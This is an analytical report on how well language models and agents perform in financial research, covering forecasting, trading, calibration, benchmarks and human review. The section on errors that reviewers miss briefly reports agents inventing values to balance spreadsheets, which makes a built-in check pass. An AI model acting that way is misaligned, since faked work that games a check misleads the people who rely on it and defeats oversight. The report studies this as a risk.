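In October 2025 Nikolaev also withdrew *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), another paper by the same three authors, on ChatGPT's summaries of company reports. According to the notice, a co-author tried and failed to replicate its key results. This is a good reason not to rely on the earnings study's 60% figure until someone has reproduced it, though it does not show that the earnings study would fail too.

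Nobody appears to have published an independent replication on the same data. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Li and others in which GPT, working from earnings press releases, predicted earnings less accurately than analysts did. *Caution Ahead*, a paper on the website of Chicago's business school, attributes much of AI models' apparent superiority in finance research to how researchers set up their tests, and points to poor numerical reasoning and look-ahead bias. If models are bad at arithmetic, it is less clear why asking GPT-4 to calculate ratios helped so much.

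### How look-ahead bias works

Look-ahead bias was already a possible problem with the agents' research reports. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) shows how it arises with the example of Kodak, the photography company:

1. In July 2020, news broke of a loan to Kodak to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. On the next trading day its shares rose by as much as 318%.
2. The press reported both the loan and the surge.
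3. Those articles almost certainly became part of the training data of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta.
4. A researcher later shows the model the headline about the loan and asks how the shares will move the next day.
5. The model predicts a rise, and the researcher counts a memory as a successful forecast.

If GPT-4's real forecasting accuracy had been 53%, the same as the analysts', remembering just 15% of the outcomes would have been enough to raise its score to 60%, by the same calculation as for leaked CFA questions.

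One way to detect the problem is to give the model a company and a date, but no news or accounts, and ask whether the shares rose or fell. Any definite answer can only come from its training data. *Agentic Trading* (2026) points out that the test itself can also introduce the bias, for example if a search tool returns an article written after the forecast date.

### The defences and their weaknesses

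Kim and colleagues relied mainly on anonymised accounts, which make it hard for a model to recall what happened to the company. But a large company's accounts are nearly unique, so a model might still recognise the figures.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, measured this risk for share prices. They replaced the names of 300 Chinese shares with codes and the dates with day numbers, then asked ten models to identify 200 samples. The models named the right share on the first guess at most 3.0% of the time and within five guesses at most 10.2% of the time, compared with about 0.3% and 1.7% for random guessing. The disguise was therefore imperfect, but the models almost never identified both the share and the approximate date, which they would usually need in order to remember what happened next.

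Anonymising also removes information that an analyst could legitimately use. One model described the drinks company Kweichow Moutai as a "liquor leader" when names were visible, which it could not have learned from the price data, but reasoned only from price patterns when names were hidden. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and ByteDance's Doubao each returned about one percentage point more over two-month periods when given names and dates. Such a small difference could be chance. If it is real, it could come from useful background knowledge, remembered prices or both.

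The second defence is to test the model on events after its training cutoff. Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo on earnings for 2023, because its training data ended in April of that year. They concluded from this and the anonymised tests that its predictions did not come from memory. But the model could have learned something about how 2023 began. A single year is also a short test, since a recession or boom moves many companies' earnings in the same direction.

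Researchers can also train models on data that stops at a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve such models, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. In a test on about 61,000 news headlines, the return associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a model's prediction was 0.26 percentage points higher when the training data covered the outcomes than when it did not. This difference is a direct estimate of look-ahead bias. But the models are tiny by current standards, and training a new leading model for every year would be extremely expensive.

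Live forecasts are the surest way to avoid testing a model on events in its training data, because the events haven't happened yet. But someone can run many forecasters and publicise only the lucky one, and live tests are often too short to show much. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), only one of nine models made money in DeepFund, a live test over 24 trading days. The US S&P 500 index fell by 6.9% over the same days, so a model could have lost money and still beaten the market.

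### Samaya's 50 forecasts

The best-known live test of earnings forecasts followed a sales pitch in October 2026, when Samaya, whose investor questions came up earlier, told Fortune that it could predict company results better than Wall Street. *AI beats analysts in predicting quarterly earnings, study shows* (Roberts, 2026) describes how the magazine tested this claim.

Fortune and Samaya chose 50 companies from ten sectors, all due to report third-quarter results between 26 October and 5 November. For each company, Samaya forecast revenue or earnings per share, whichever mattered more for that company, and submitted its forecast at least a day before the results. The human baseline was Bloomberg's consensus, which combines the forecasts of the analysts who follow a company. Samaya's forecast was closer to the reported figure for 40 companies, and the consensus was closer for ten.

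The size of the errors varied a lot among the companies for which Roberts gives figures:

| Company and measure | Samaya | Consensus | Actual | Samaya's error | Consensus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, revenue | $34.52bn | $34.77bn | $34.31bn | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| UPS, earnings per share | $1.65 | $1.62 | $1.67 | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Palantir, revenue | $2.30bn | $2.18bn | $2.31bn | 0.4% | 5.6% |
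| Permian Resources, earnings per share | $0.69 | $0.625 | $0.69 | 0% | 9.4% |
| Yum Brands, earnings per share | $1.42 | $1.49 | $1.56 | 9.0% | 4.5% |

If each comparison had been a coin toss, the chance of winning at least 40 of 50 would be about one in 80,000, so luck on individual companies is a poor explanation. A shared cause is more plausible, because all the results came from the same two weeks. Companies beat the consensus more often than they miss it, partly because managers like to steer analysts towards targets they can beat. In a quarter when most companies beat the consensus, anyone who added a little to each consensus figure would have won most of the comparisons. Samaya can't have relied on this alone, since it correctly went below the consensus on Verizon. Comparing it with a consensus adjusted for companies' tendency to beat it would show how much of Samaya's lead remains.

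Timing may have helped as well. Some estimates in a consensus can be weeks old, while a system that forecasts the day before an earnings release can use everything published since, including competitors' results. Samaya also approached Fortune, which it is unlikely to have done if its forecasts had been poor in private tests. These points don't make the result wrong, but the test needs repeating over several quarters, on companies that Samaya has no part in choosing.

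### Beating the consensus and beating an analyst

A consensus is usually more accurate than a typical analyst, because individual errors partly cancel out. Beating it is an achievement, but some of the analysts behind it may still have been more accurate. Suppose three analysts had forecast $1.55, $1.63 and $1.68 for UPS, which average to the $1.62 consensus in the table. Samaya's forecast of $1.65 was closer than the consensus to the actual $1.67, but the third analyst's would have been closer still.

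Published forecasts may also differ from what analysts believe. Bank analysts have reasons to keep their forecasts close to those of other analysts and to stay on good terms with the managers of the companies they cover. Hedge fund analysts normally don't publish their forecasts, because the fund hopes to trade on them before others reach the same view, so Fortune's test could not include them.

Samaya's own explanation of its losses fits this. Its chief executive, Maithra Raghu, told Roberts that the consensus tended to be more accurate for very large companies, on which there is a lot of private research. Samaya had trained its system mostly on public material such as filings, news reports and interview transcripts. Among these large companies, the consensus was closer on Amazon and Google, for example.

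A fund profits from an earnings forecast only when it is better than the one already reflected in the share price. If other investors also expect Palantir to beat the consensus, its share price will have risen before the results come out, so a forecast more accurate than the consensus may not make money.

### Ten models trading Chinese shares

Zhu and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the AI company StepFun, tested ten models directly on trading. Each model managed a simulated portfolio of one million yuan, investing in the 300 companies of China's CSI 300 index from January 2024 to 10 April 2026. The models could look up past prices and trading volumes, with names and dates disguised, but had no news or company accounts. They could not bet on falling prices, and they paid a fee on every trade.

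The researchers then divided each portfolio's return into three parts. The first comes from the rise of the market as a whole. The second comes from style, meaning a general preference for some kind of share, such as those that have risen recently. What remains is selection, the part due to choosing particular shares within a style. For Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus the parts were

41.8 + 29.2 − 0.7 = 70.3%.

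This is less than the model's headline return of 85.3%, probably because the breakdown adds daily returns without compounding them and averages several runs.

| Portfolio | Total return (%) | Part due to selection (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3 | −14.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 61.0 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8 | 0.2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.3 | −7.4 |
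| CSI 300 index | 36.9 | |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 21.9 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3 | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4 | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6 | −61.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2 | −77.8 |

Half the models beat the index, but only Claude Opus 4.7 gained from stock selection, and its gain was close to zero. Frequent trading added to the losses of the weakest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 traded shares worth about 100 times their portfolios each year. At fees of 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales, this trading alone would cost about 10% of the portfolio a year.

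Even Qwen's large lead over the index could be luck. Its information ratio, which is the average yearly lead divided by how much that lead varies, was 0.48. Multiplying this by the square root of the number of years shows how many standard errors the lead is from zero:

0.48 × √2.17 ≈ 0.7.

Researchers usually look for a value of about two. Qwen would need roughly 17 years of trading at the same ratio to reach it. Qwen was also the best of ten models, and the best of ten is likely to look good by chance.

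Results from one market and one period can't establish which model is the best investor, though they can show that high returns are possible without skill at selecting shares. The index rose by 24.3% in about two months of autumn 2024, so returns depended heavily on what each model happened to hold in those weeks. The same models might rank quite differently in the United States or during a long decline.

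The investment strategist Joachim Klement draws a stronger conclusion in *AI cannot pick stocks* (2026). He considers the headline returns misleading and the selection figures the real result, and thinks AI is still some way from making stock pickers more productive. He is right about the returns, because an investor can buy recently risen shares through a cheap fund without paying for a model's judgement. But the models had only prices and volumes, and a human stock picker who could not read the accounts or know what a company sells might do no better. The study did not test this, as it had no human participants.

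It did include 18 conventional forecasting programs, trained on earlier price data. Fourteen of them beat the index, compared with five of the ten language models. The best conventional program returned 86.6%, and its largest fall from a peak was 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen. A bank has little reason to prefer a language model for trading on price patterns alone.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes FINSABER, which retested trading strategies that had appeared to perform well on three to eight shares over a few months. Over 20 years and more than 100 shares, including companies that later failed, most of their advantage disappeared. A longer test of the past gives a model more chances to use its memory of what happened, so look-ahead bias should have improved these results. Any advantage may also fade as others copy it. The survey cites a study in which models' readings of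 headlines predicted the next day's returns, but less well as the use of language models spread.

### Hedge-Bench and agreement with experts

Because it takes so long to tell skill from luck by outcomes, some researchers score how closely a model's reasoning matches an expert's. *Hedge-Bench* (Cho, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) is a test based on recorded phone calls, in each of which two hedge fund analysts discussed a company they both knew. The researchers turned the transcripts into rubrics for 102 tasks. Each task has a topic, a set of documents and three or four themes that the agent must cover.

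One task is about the satellite company Iridium and its business with armed forces. The task's first theme is the advantage of Iridium's radio frequencies. The rubric lists three points from the analysts' reasoning, such as that these frequencies still work in storms and under dense foliage. An agent must make two of the three, and gets no credit for a point based on a claim that its sources don't support. To pass the task, it must cover every theme and reconcile conflicting evidence.

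Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the eight models, solved just over 15% of tasks on a single attempt (pass@1). This score looks low partly because a model must cover every theme in a task to solve it. Sonnet covered 56.4% of the themes on average. If it had that chance of covering each theme independently, it would solve about 18% of three-theme tasks (0.564³) and 10% of four-theme tasks (0.564⁴). The study also has no human baseline, and a second pair of analysts might have raised different points about Iridium and failed too.

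A language model wrote each rubric in a single pass, so the rubrics are less directly the work of experts than the test's design suggests. Cho and colleagues accept that a rubric could differ from what the analysts said on the calls. They criticise other tests for relying on LLM judges, but they used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade the answers in their own. Trata, the company behind the test, owns the rights to a large collection of such calls, which is worth more if models still have something to learn from it.

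An agent could score full marks on Hedge-Bench and still be wrong about a company. Agents earn marks for making points that two analysts made, and nobody checked later whether those points proved correct. Outside reviewers of the tasks found that analysts largely agreed on which questions mattered and disagreed mostly about the answers. For example, two analysts could agree that the future of DraftKings, a betting company, depends on competition from prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events. One might expect it to lose many customers and the other very few. An agent that discussed the issue well could match either analyst, although only one can be right.

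An agent can also be right and score badly, because Cho and colleagues neither award nor deduct points for reasoning outside the rubric. In the Iridium task, one agent earned no extra points for connecting the physics of the frequencies to the regulations that keep competitors out, although reviewers thought this went further than the analysts had.

Agreement with experts is still worth measuring, because a fund manager can't wait ten years to find out whether an agent has judgement, and an agent that misses the question every specialist would ask first is unlikely to be useful. But the link between good analysis and good forecasts is weaker than it seems. Among the graded research reports, those from the firm with the lower marks gave much better buy and sell recommendations.

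Researchers could test that link. On the day of each call, the two analysts and each agent would write down a forecast, such as Iridium's revenue a year later. The researchers would score the agents against the rubric straight away and everyone's forecasts after a year. If the agents with the highest rubric scores also made the best forecasts, a fund could use agreement with experts as an early sign of skill. If they didn't, Hedge-Bench would measure only how much an agent reasons like a hedge fund analyst.

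## Repeatability, confidence and the detection of errors

Most of the scores so far are averages, which don't show whether a model that solves a task once would solve it again, whether it states less confidence in its wrong answers, or whether a reviewer would notice its mistakes. Models with the same average can differ a lot in these respects. In a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 both solved 64% of tasks on a single attempt, but Claude solved 54% of the tasks on every one of five attempts, compared with 41% for Gemini.

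### The same task five times

The test, described in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026), has 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents, in fields such as trade statistics, health spending and financial modelling. Each question has one correct answer. The agents can run code, open web pages and view images, and the firm keeps the questions private to limit contamination. In August 2026 it ran 26 models on every question five times and reported three measures:

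- pass@1: the average share of tasks that a model solves on a single attempt.
- pass@5: the share it solves at least once in five attempts.
- pass^5: the share it solves on all five attempts.

Gemini's pass@5 was 81%. If it had had a 64% chance on every task and its errors had been independent, it would have solved

1 − 0.36⁵ ≈ 99%

of the tasks at least once and

0.64⁵ ≈ 11%

every time. The real results, 81% and 41%, are much closer together. The tasks must therefore differ greatly in difficulty for Gemini, so that it nearly always solves some and nearly never solves others. It solved about 33 of the 80 tasks every time, 15 never and 32 on some attempts but not others. On those 32 it was right a little over half the time.

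A model that sometimes fails a task can still solve it five times in a row. If it has a 90% chance of success on each run, this will happen 59% of the time, so Gemini would probably fail some of the 33 tasks if someone ran them often enough.

The last column of the table shows how much of each model's success came from tasks it solved every time.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^5 | Correct answers from tasks solved every time |
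|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66 | 50 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 54 | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64 | 41 | 64% |

More than a third of Gemini's correct answers were on tasks that it also got wrong at least once. The ranking of the models is less certain than it appears in the table, because the top three differed by only four tasks out of 80. Price was a poor guide to repeatability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Chinese model MiMo-V2.5-Pro both had a pass^5 of 20%, although they cost $1.34 and $0.05 per task respectively.

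Newer models have improved on these results. On the current leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest pass^5, at 62.5%. Inkling 2 Small leads on pass@1 with 71.3%, and Inkling 2 Mini leads on pass@5 with 91.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra is not among the top three on pass@1, so its pass@1 is at most 70.5%. At least 88% of its correct answers therefore came from tasks it solved in all five attempts.

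The right measure depends on how easily someone can check an answer. A high pass@5 is valuable if a bank can test each result against a known total, because it can run the model five times and keep the answer that matches. Most analysis has no such total, so an employee may have to redo the work to find out which of the five answers is right, in which case using the model has saved no time.

### Agreement between attempts

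A bank could instead accept an answer only when all five attempts agree and send the rest to an analyst. This would catch an error unless the model repeated it in all five attempts. Gemini failed 19% of the tasks in all five attempts. If it gave the same wrong answer every time on each of these tasks, the bank would accept answers to 60% of all tasks, and 32% of the accepted answers (19/60) would be wrong, only slightly below the 36% error rate of single attempts. If the wrong answers always differed, the bank would accept no errors. Artificial Analysis has not published how often the wrong answers matched.

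The most common fault could easily recur on repeated attempts. Artificial Analysis classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models and found that in 57% of them the model had committed early to a wrong source or interpretation and kept to it. The benchmark's published examples use California's reports on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. For 2024 the agent receives one workbook on Medicaid and another on the children's programme, CHIP. If a question asks about both programmes, an agent that decides at the start that only the first workbook matters could do every later calculation correctly and still give the wrong total. It might well make the same choice on the next attempt.

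Other faults varied by model, and one attempt could have several. Gemini made errors in modelling, scaling or adding up in 51% of its failures, which was above average, and skipped checks in 39%. xAI's Grok 4.5 misread technical terms in only 23% of its failures, compared with a median of 38% for the ten models, but replaced what the documents said with its own assumptions in 54% (median 43%). A reviewer should therefore concentrate on the calculations with Gemini and on the sources with Grok. Using one model to check another could also help because their faults differ, although models often chose the same wrong option on the FinExam-10K exam questions.

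Disagreement is harder to interpret when a question has several defensible methods. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used AI agents to repeat a 2024 study by Menkveld and colleagues, in which many human analysts worked on the same research questions. The human analysts' results differed because they chose different methods, variation that researchers call nonstandard error. The agents' results also differed, largely because of the same choices that human researchers make.

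The agents still did not settle on one best method after other agents reviewed their papers. Their methods converged somewhat, but this seems to have come from imitating example papers rather than judging which method was better. Agreement between agents that have seen one another's work is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Two analysts who value the same company will seldom produce the same figure, so a bank can't reject a model just because its valuations vary. The AA-AnalystAgent questions, however, each have a correct answer, so any different answer is an error.

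### Stated confidence

Calibration is the match between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. Suppose a model answers ten questions with 90% confidence and gets six right, then answers another ten with 60% confidence and gets five right. It is overconfident by 30 points on the first group and by 10 on the second. One common measure squares these differences, averages them and takes the square root:

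√((0.30² + 0.10²) / 2) ≈ 0.22.

The calibration error is 22%, slightly more than the simple average of 20%, because squaring gives extra weight to large differences.

Li and colleagues used this measure in ICBCBench, sorting the answers by confidence and dividing them into groups of ten. In April 2026 they asked 19 systems to state a confidence between 0% and 100% for each answer to the 80 checkable questions. The table shows six of the systems.

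| System | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 | 58.75 | 41.25 | 46.23 |
| Gemini deep research | 51.25 | 48.75 | 50.77 |
| o3 deep research | 35.00 | 65.00 | 61.11 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 27.50 | 72.50 | 52.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.50 | 77.50 | 39.24 |
| Grok 3 | 7.50 | 92.50 | 84.70 |

If a system claimed 100% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would equal its share of wrong answers, or be slightly higher because accuracy varies by chance between groups of ten answers. The calibration errors of OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 and Gemini deep research were about as large as if they had claimed to be certain of every answer. Claude Opus 4.7's calibration error was about half its share of wrong answers, so it must have expressed a good deal of doubt.

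Li and colleagues describe six systems as both accurate and well calibrated, meaning more than 30% correct answers and a calibration error below 60%. In their published figures, only five systems meet both criteria, and all five have a calibration error larger than their share of wrong answers. These systems had lower calibration errors than most because they were right more often, and there is no sign that they were less confident when wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest calibration error of all 19 systems, but its accuracy was too low to qualify.

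Search tools may have made this worse. GPT-5.5 by itself had a calibration error 20 points below its share of wrong answers. In OpenClaw, where it could search the web, its accuracy more than doubled but that gap disappeared, possibly because finding a web page that seems to answer the question raises the model's confidence whether or not the page is right. The study did not test this explanation.

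The paper also states that a calibration error above 80% means that a system's confidence is essentially unrelated to whether it is correct, but this does not follow. A model that states 95% confidence in its few correct answers and 90% in its many wrong ones would have a very large calibration error, yet a bank could catch every error by sending answers below 93% confidence to a reviewer. Conversely, a model that is right on 60% of questions and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to review. To set up such a review, a bank would need to know how often each system was right at each level of confidence.

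Li and colleagues deliberately chose questions that are hard for language models, which exaggerates most models' overconfidence. On routine questions, the models' stated confidence might be close to their actual accuracy.

### Guessing and declining to answer

A model can also decline to answer when it is uncertain. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with factual questions on business, law, health, science and other subjects. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the test has 3,000 questions and each model gets one attempt. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part.

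Leading models differed widely on this in autumn 2026. In October the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. These figures cover all subjects, so the rates for finance alone could differ.

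The rate does not measure how often a user will see a wrong answer, because a model that knows more has fewer questions left to guess on. The firm's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, helps to estimate how often that happens. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67, so it got about 12% wrong. It therefore guessed on about 12 of the 21 questions in every hundred that it did not answer correctly, a rate of roughly 57%.

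The same arithmetic gives the other missing figures in the table. Each row is per 100 questions, apart from the guess rate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher guess rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers. Compared with Gemini 4 Argon, it gives 31 more right answers and ten more wrong ones per hundred questions. Fable is a better choice than Argon if a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. The harm could easily be greater than that when a figure goes into a loan decision unchecked, and Argon would then be the better choice because it declines to answer more often.

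A low guess rate alone is weak evidence of a model's quality. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the current leaderboard, at 8%. The rate also varies with a model's settings. At medium effort, Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 4% of the questions it could not answer, compared with 11% at high effort.

Models have improved quickly on this test. In November 2025, the best ones gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on an earlier version of the test, the rate of guessing fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The rate rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so newer models do not always guess less.

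Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for different measures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's rate as 4.2% on the model's launch page, then changed it to 2% within about three hours. OpenAI told the magazine that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the model's performance. Neither figure can be the same measure as the roughly 50% that Artificial Analysis found. A bank that compares suppliers needs to know whether each company's rate is a share of all answers or only of the questions that the model couldn't answer correctly.

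### Errors that reviewers miss

Banks usually rely on human review to catch a model's errors, but some errors are hard to see in the finished work. When an agent chooses the wrong source at the start, the rest of its work can still be consistent and its arithmetic correct. Agents also invented values to balance spreadsheets, which was worse because it made the built-in check pass.

Reviewers may also lack the time to look closely. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) studied analysts at banks and brokers who had an AI platform connected to financial and market data. When the analysts faced heavy workloads and had a lot of information to process, AI made their earnings forecasts less accurate. The paper attributes this to the AI's material adding to what they already had to read. This is evidence that AI can worsen a professional's work, but not that the analysts overlooked false statements,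 because correct but unimportant information could have had the same effect.

The paper also cites studies by Bertomeu and others (2025) and Sheng and others (2026) in which access to AI tools improved forecasts or investment returns. These results are compatible with the decline, because it appeared only when analysts' attention was stretched. None of these findings establishes that a person with AI does better than either alone. To show that, researchers would need to compare the analyst, the model and the two together on the same forecasts.

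According to surveys cited in the same paper, most analysts and investors worry about errors and bias in AI output, but this does not mean that they find the errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate. Someone may doubt an answer, not check it, and use it anyway.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment outside finance, experienced tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring, some of whom saw an AI's suggested answers. When the suggestion was wrong, the tutors also answered wrongly 66.0% of the time and the public 75.5%. Participants who saw no suggestions did significantly better on the same questions, so the wrong suggestions caused some of these errors, though some people would have made the same mistakes unaided.

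Expertise helped by only 9.5 points. When the AI gave written reasons for its suggestion without highlighting the relevant text, the tutors and the public did not differ significantly. This matters for finance because research agents nearly always give reasons, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer may be harder to reject than the answer alone. But judging a tutoring session is very different from checking a valuation, and a credit analyst who can trace a figure to a filing might do much better.

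Experiments of this kind also need correct AI output, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) planted errors in three of five AI-written plans and drafts and left the other two correct. It counted both missed errors and unnecessary corrections. Participants generally judged the work less accurately when it contained errors.

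Both kinds of mistake determine whether review is worth having. Let e be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, m the share of those that are still wrong after review, and b the share of correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. The share of wrong answers after review is

e × m + (1 − e) × b.

Take a model that is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer who, like the tutors, ends up wrong on 66% of those answers. If the reviewer also spoils 2% of the correct answers, 8.4% are wrong after review, only slightly fewer than before. Review makes the work better only if

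b < e × (1 − m) / (1 − e),

which here is about 3.8%. If the model's error rate falls to 2% and the reviewer is no better at catching errors, the limit falls to 0.7%. The reviewer would then have to leave more than 99% of correct answers alone for the reviewed work to be more accurate than the model's.

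## Whether such models should support financial decisions

The case for using a language model in a financial decision is strongest when the firm itself bears the loss from a mistake and can still correct it. It is weaker when clients or borrowers bear the loss, and weakest for trades that nobody approves individually. A model may make fewer errors than a person and still lead to worse decisions if its errors are harder to catch or if many firms make the same ones at once.

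### Four uses and who bears the loss

| Use | Who bears most of the loss | Whether anyone can reverse a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research | The firm | Yes, until someone acts on it |
| Credit decisions | The bank if a borrower defaults; the applicant if the bank wrongly refuses a loan | Partly, since a bank can seldom recall a loan early |
| Advice to clients | The client | Partly, since the client can often sell but keeps the loss |
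| Trading without approval of each order | The firm, or the investors in its fund | Hardly ever, once the order has gone through |

Internal research is the safest use because an analyst can throw away a bad draft with little harm done, but this depends on how people use the draft. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, found that summarising information is still their most common use of generative AI, according to the law firm Debevoise's summary, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). If a credit committee reads only a summary of a borrower's file and not the file itself, the summary is no longer just internal research, because an omission can decide the loan.

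A bank finds out when a borrower defaults, but normally never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants would repay. A bank that lends to all 1,000 has a default rate of 10%. If a model approves only 500 and ten of those default, the rate falls to 2%, but the model has also turned away 410 people who would have repaid. The bank's records show the lower default rate but not these mistaken refusals, so the model looks like a great success.

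When financial advice is wrong, the client bears the loss and may be unable to undo it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2026), lists complex, higher-risk and illiquid products sold to ordinary investors among its examination priorities for the coming year. Illiquid products are hard to sell quickly, so a client who discovers that a recommendation was wrong may have to keep the investment.

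Trading is different because mistakes can accumulate before anyone notices. In August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The software was conventional, but an agent with the same market access could do similar damage. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post for FINRA, Ruppert lists agents that devise and execute trading strategies among the types that brokers are beginning to explore.

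### The case for supervised use

The conclusion that supervised use of language models improves financial decisions doesn't follow from the premises usually given for it, though each is at least partly true: human experts also make mistakes, models are cheaper and faster, and a person can check what they produce.

Underwriters made more mistakes than GPT-5.2 when copying figures from borrowers' accounts. One objection to using models is that firms have spent decades building their checks around human mistakes. Supervisors know that tired analysts mistype figures and that careful analysts usually ask when they are unsure. Ruppert warns that agents lack tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job and seldom write down. He adds that agents may be less transparent or predictable than traditional supervision assumes.

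Firms can learn a model's typical faults too, perhaps faster than an individual's, because all users of a model see the same faults. That knowledge goes out of date when the supplier replaces the model, so firms have good reason to follow FINRA's suggestion, reported by Debevoise, to record which version they used and when.

Few dispute that models are faster, though reviewing and correcting their work takes up some of the time saved. Firms also pay a fixed cost for controls. FINRA encourages them to track model versions, log prompts and outputs, and check regularly for errors and bias. As an invented example, suppose these controls cost $200,000 a year and each memo saves $400 after review. The firm would need to produce 500 memos a year to break even, which is easy for a large bank but might be impossible for a small adviser.

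Because models are cheap, they can also do work that nobody would otherwise do. *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, suggests that AI could help to close "advice gaps", which arise when people who would benefit from financial advice don't get any. Their alternative to a model is usually no adviser, so even a mediocre model might help. It could also do harm, because someone without advice who leaves their money in a savings account earns little but avoids the loss that a bad recommendation could cause.

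The weakest premise in the case for supervised use is that a person can check the output. In the tutoring experiment, even experienced tutors often accepted an AI's wrong suggestions. Defenders of supervised use can reply that this result comes from one way of working, and that a bank can design a better one. For example, it could require the agent to link every figure to a page in a filing, and give reviewers enough time to follow the links.

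A bank can also measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in drafts and counting how many they find. A precise estimate takes many drafts. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 60%, but the standard error is about 7 points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, because someone had to think of them first.

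### Errors that get past the reviewer

The share of decisions that still contain an error after review is

error rate × share of errors that the reviewer misses.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Who writes the draft | Drafts with an error | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5% | 60% | 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% |
| Person | 10% | 90% | 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% |

The model makes half as many errors as the person, but reviewers miss twice as many of its errors. The number of missed errors would be equal if reviewers caught 80% of the model's errors or if the model's error rate fell to 2.5%. Studies that compare the accuracy of models and experts measure only the error rates in the first column, so they can't show which arrangement leads to better decisions.

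It is uncertain whether real reviewers catch a smaller share of models' errors than of people's. They might, because a careless analyst's draft often looks careless, while a model's draft can be tidy and consistent even when it starts from the wrong figure. But reviewers may also be more suspicious of a machine than of a colleague they like and trust.

The cost of each error also matters. Suppose each error that gets through costs $10,000. Over 1,000 decisions, the model's 20 errors cost $200,000 and the person's ten cost $100,000. The model is then worth using only if it saves more than $100 of work per decision. Using it for a credit memo that takes several hours to write would easily save that much.

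But the calculation assumes that the same party gets the saving and bears the loss. This is roughly true of internal research. When a firm advises clients, it saves the $100 and the clients pay for the extra errors, so the firm could profit while leaving its clients worse off. Making firms compensate clients for bad advice reduces this problem, but only for mistakes that clients notice and can prove.

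A firm could also reverse the roles, so that a person writes the draft, a colleague reviews it and the model checks it last. In the invented example, ten errors per 1,000 decisions remain after the colleague's review. If the model finds half of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 correct decisions, it flags about 55 decisions, of which only five contain errors. Checking these at 15 minutes each takes about 14 hours and saves $50,000. The model adds no errors as long as the person rejects its bad suggestions. This arrangement lacks the time savings that make models attractive, but there is a better case that it improves decisions.

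The few measured results from workplaces are mixed. Accountants who used AI software closed the monthly books sooner, while overloaded analysts with an AI platform made less accurate earnings forecasts. This may be because books have to agree with one another, so many mistakes show up as a difference between two totals, whereas nothing shows that a forecast is wrong until the company reports. Neither result shows how many errors reviewers missed.

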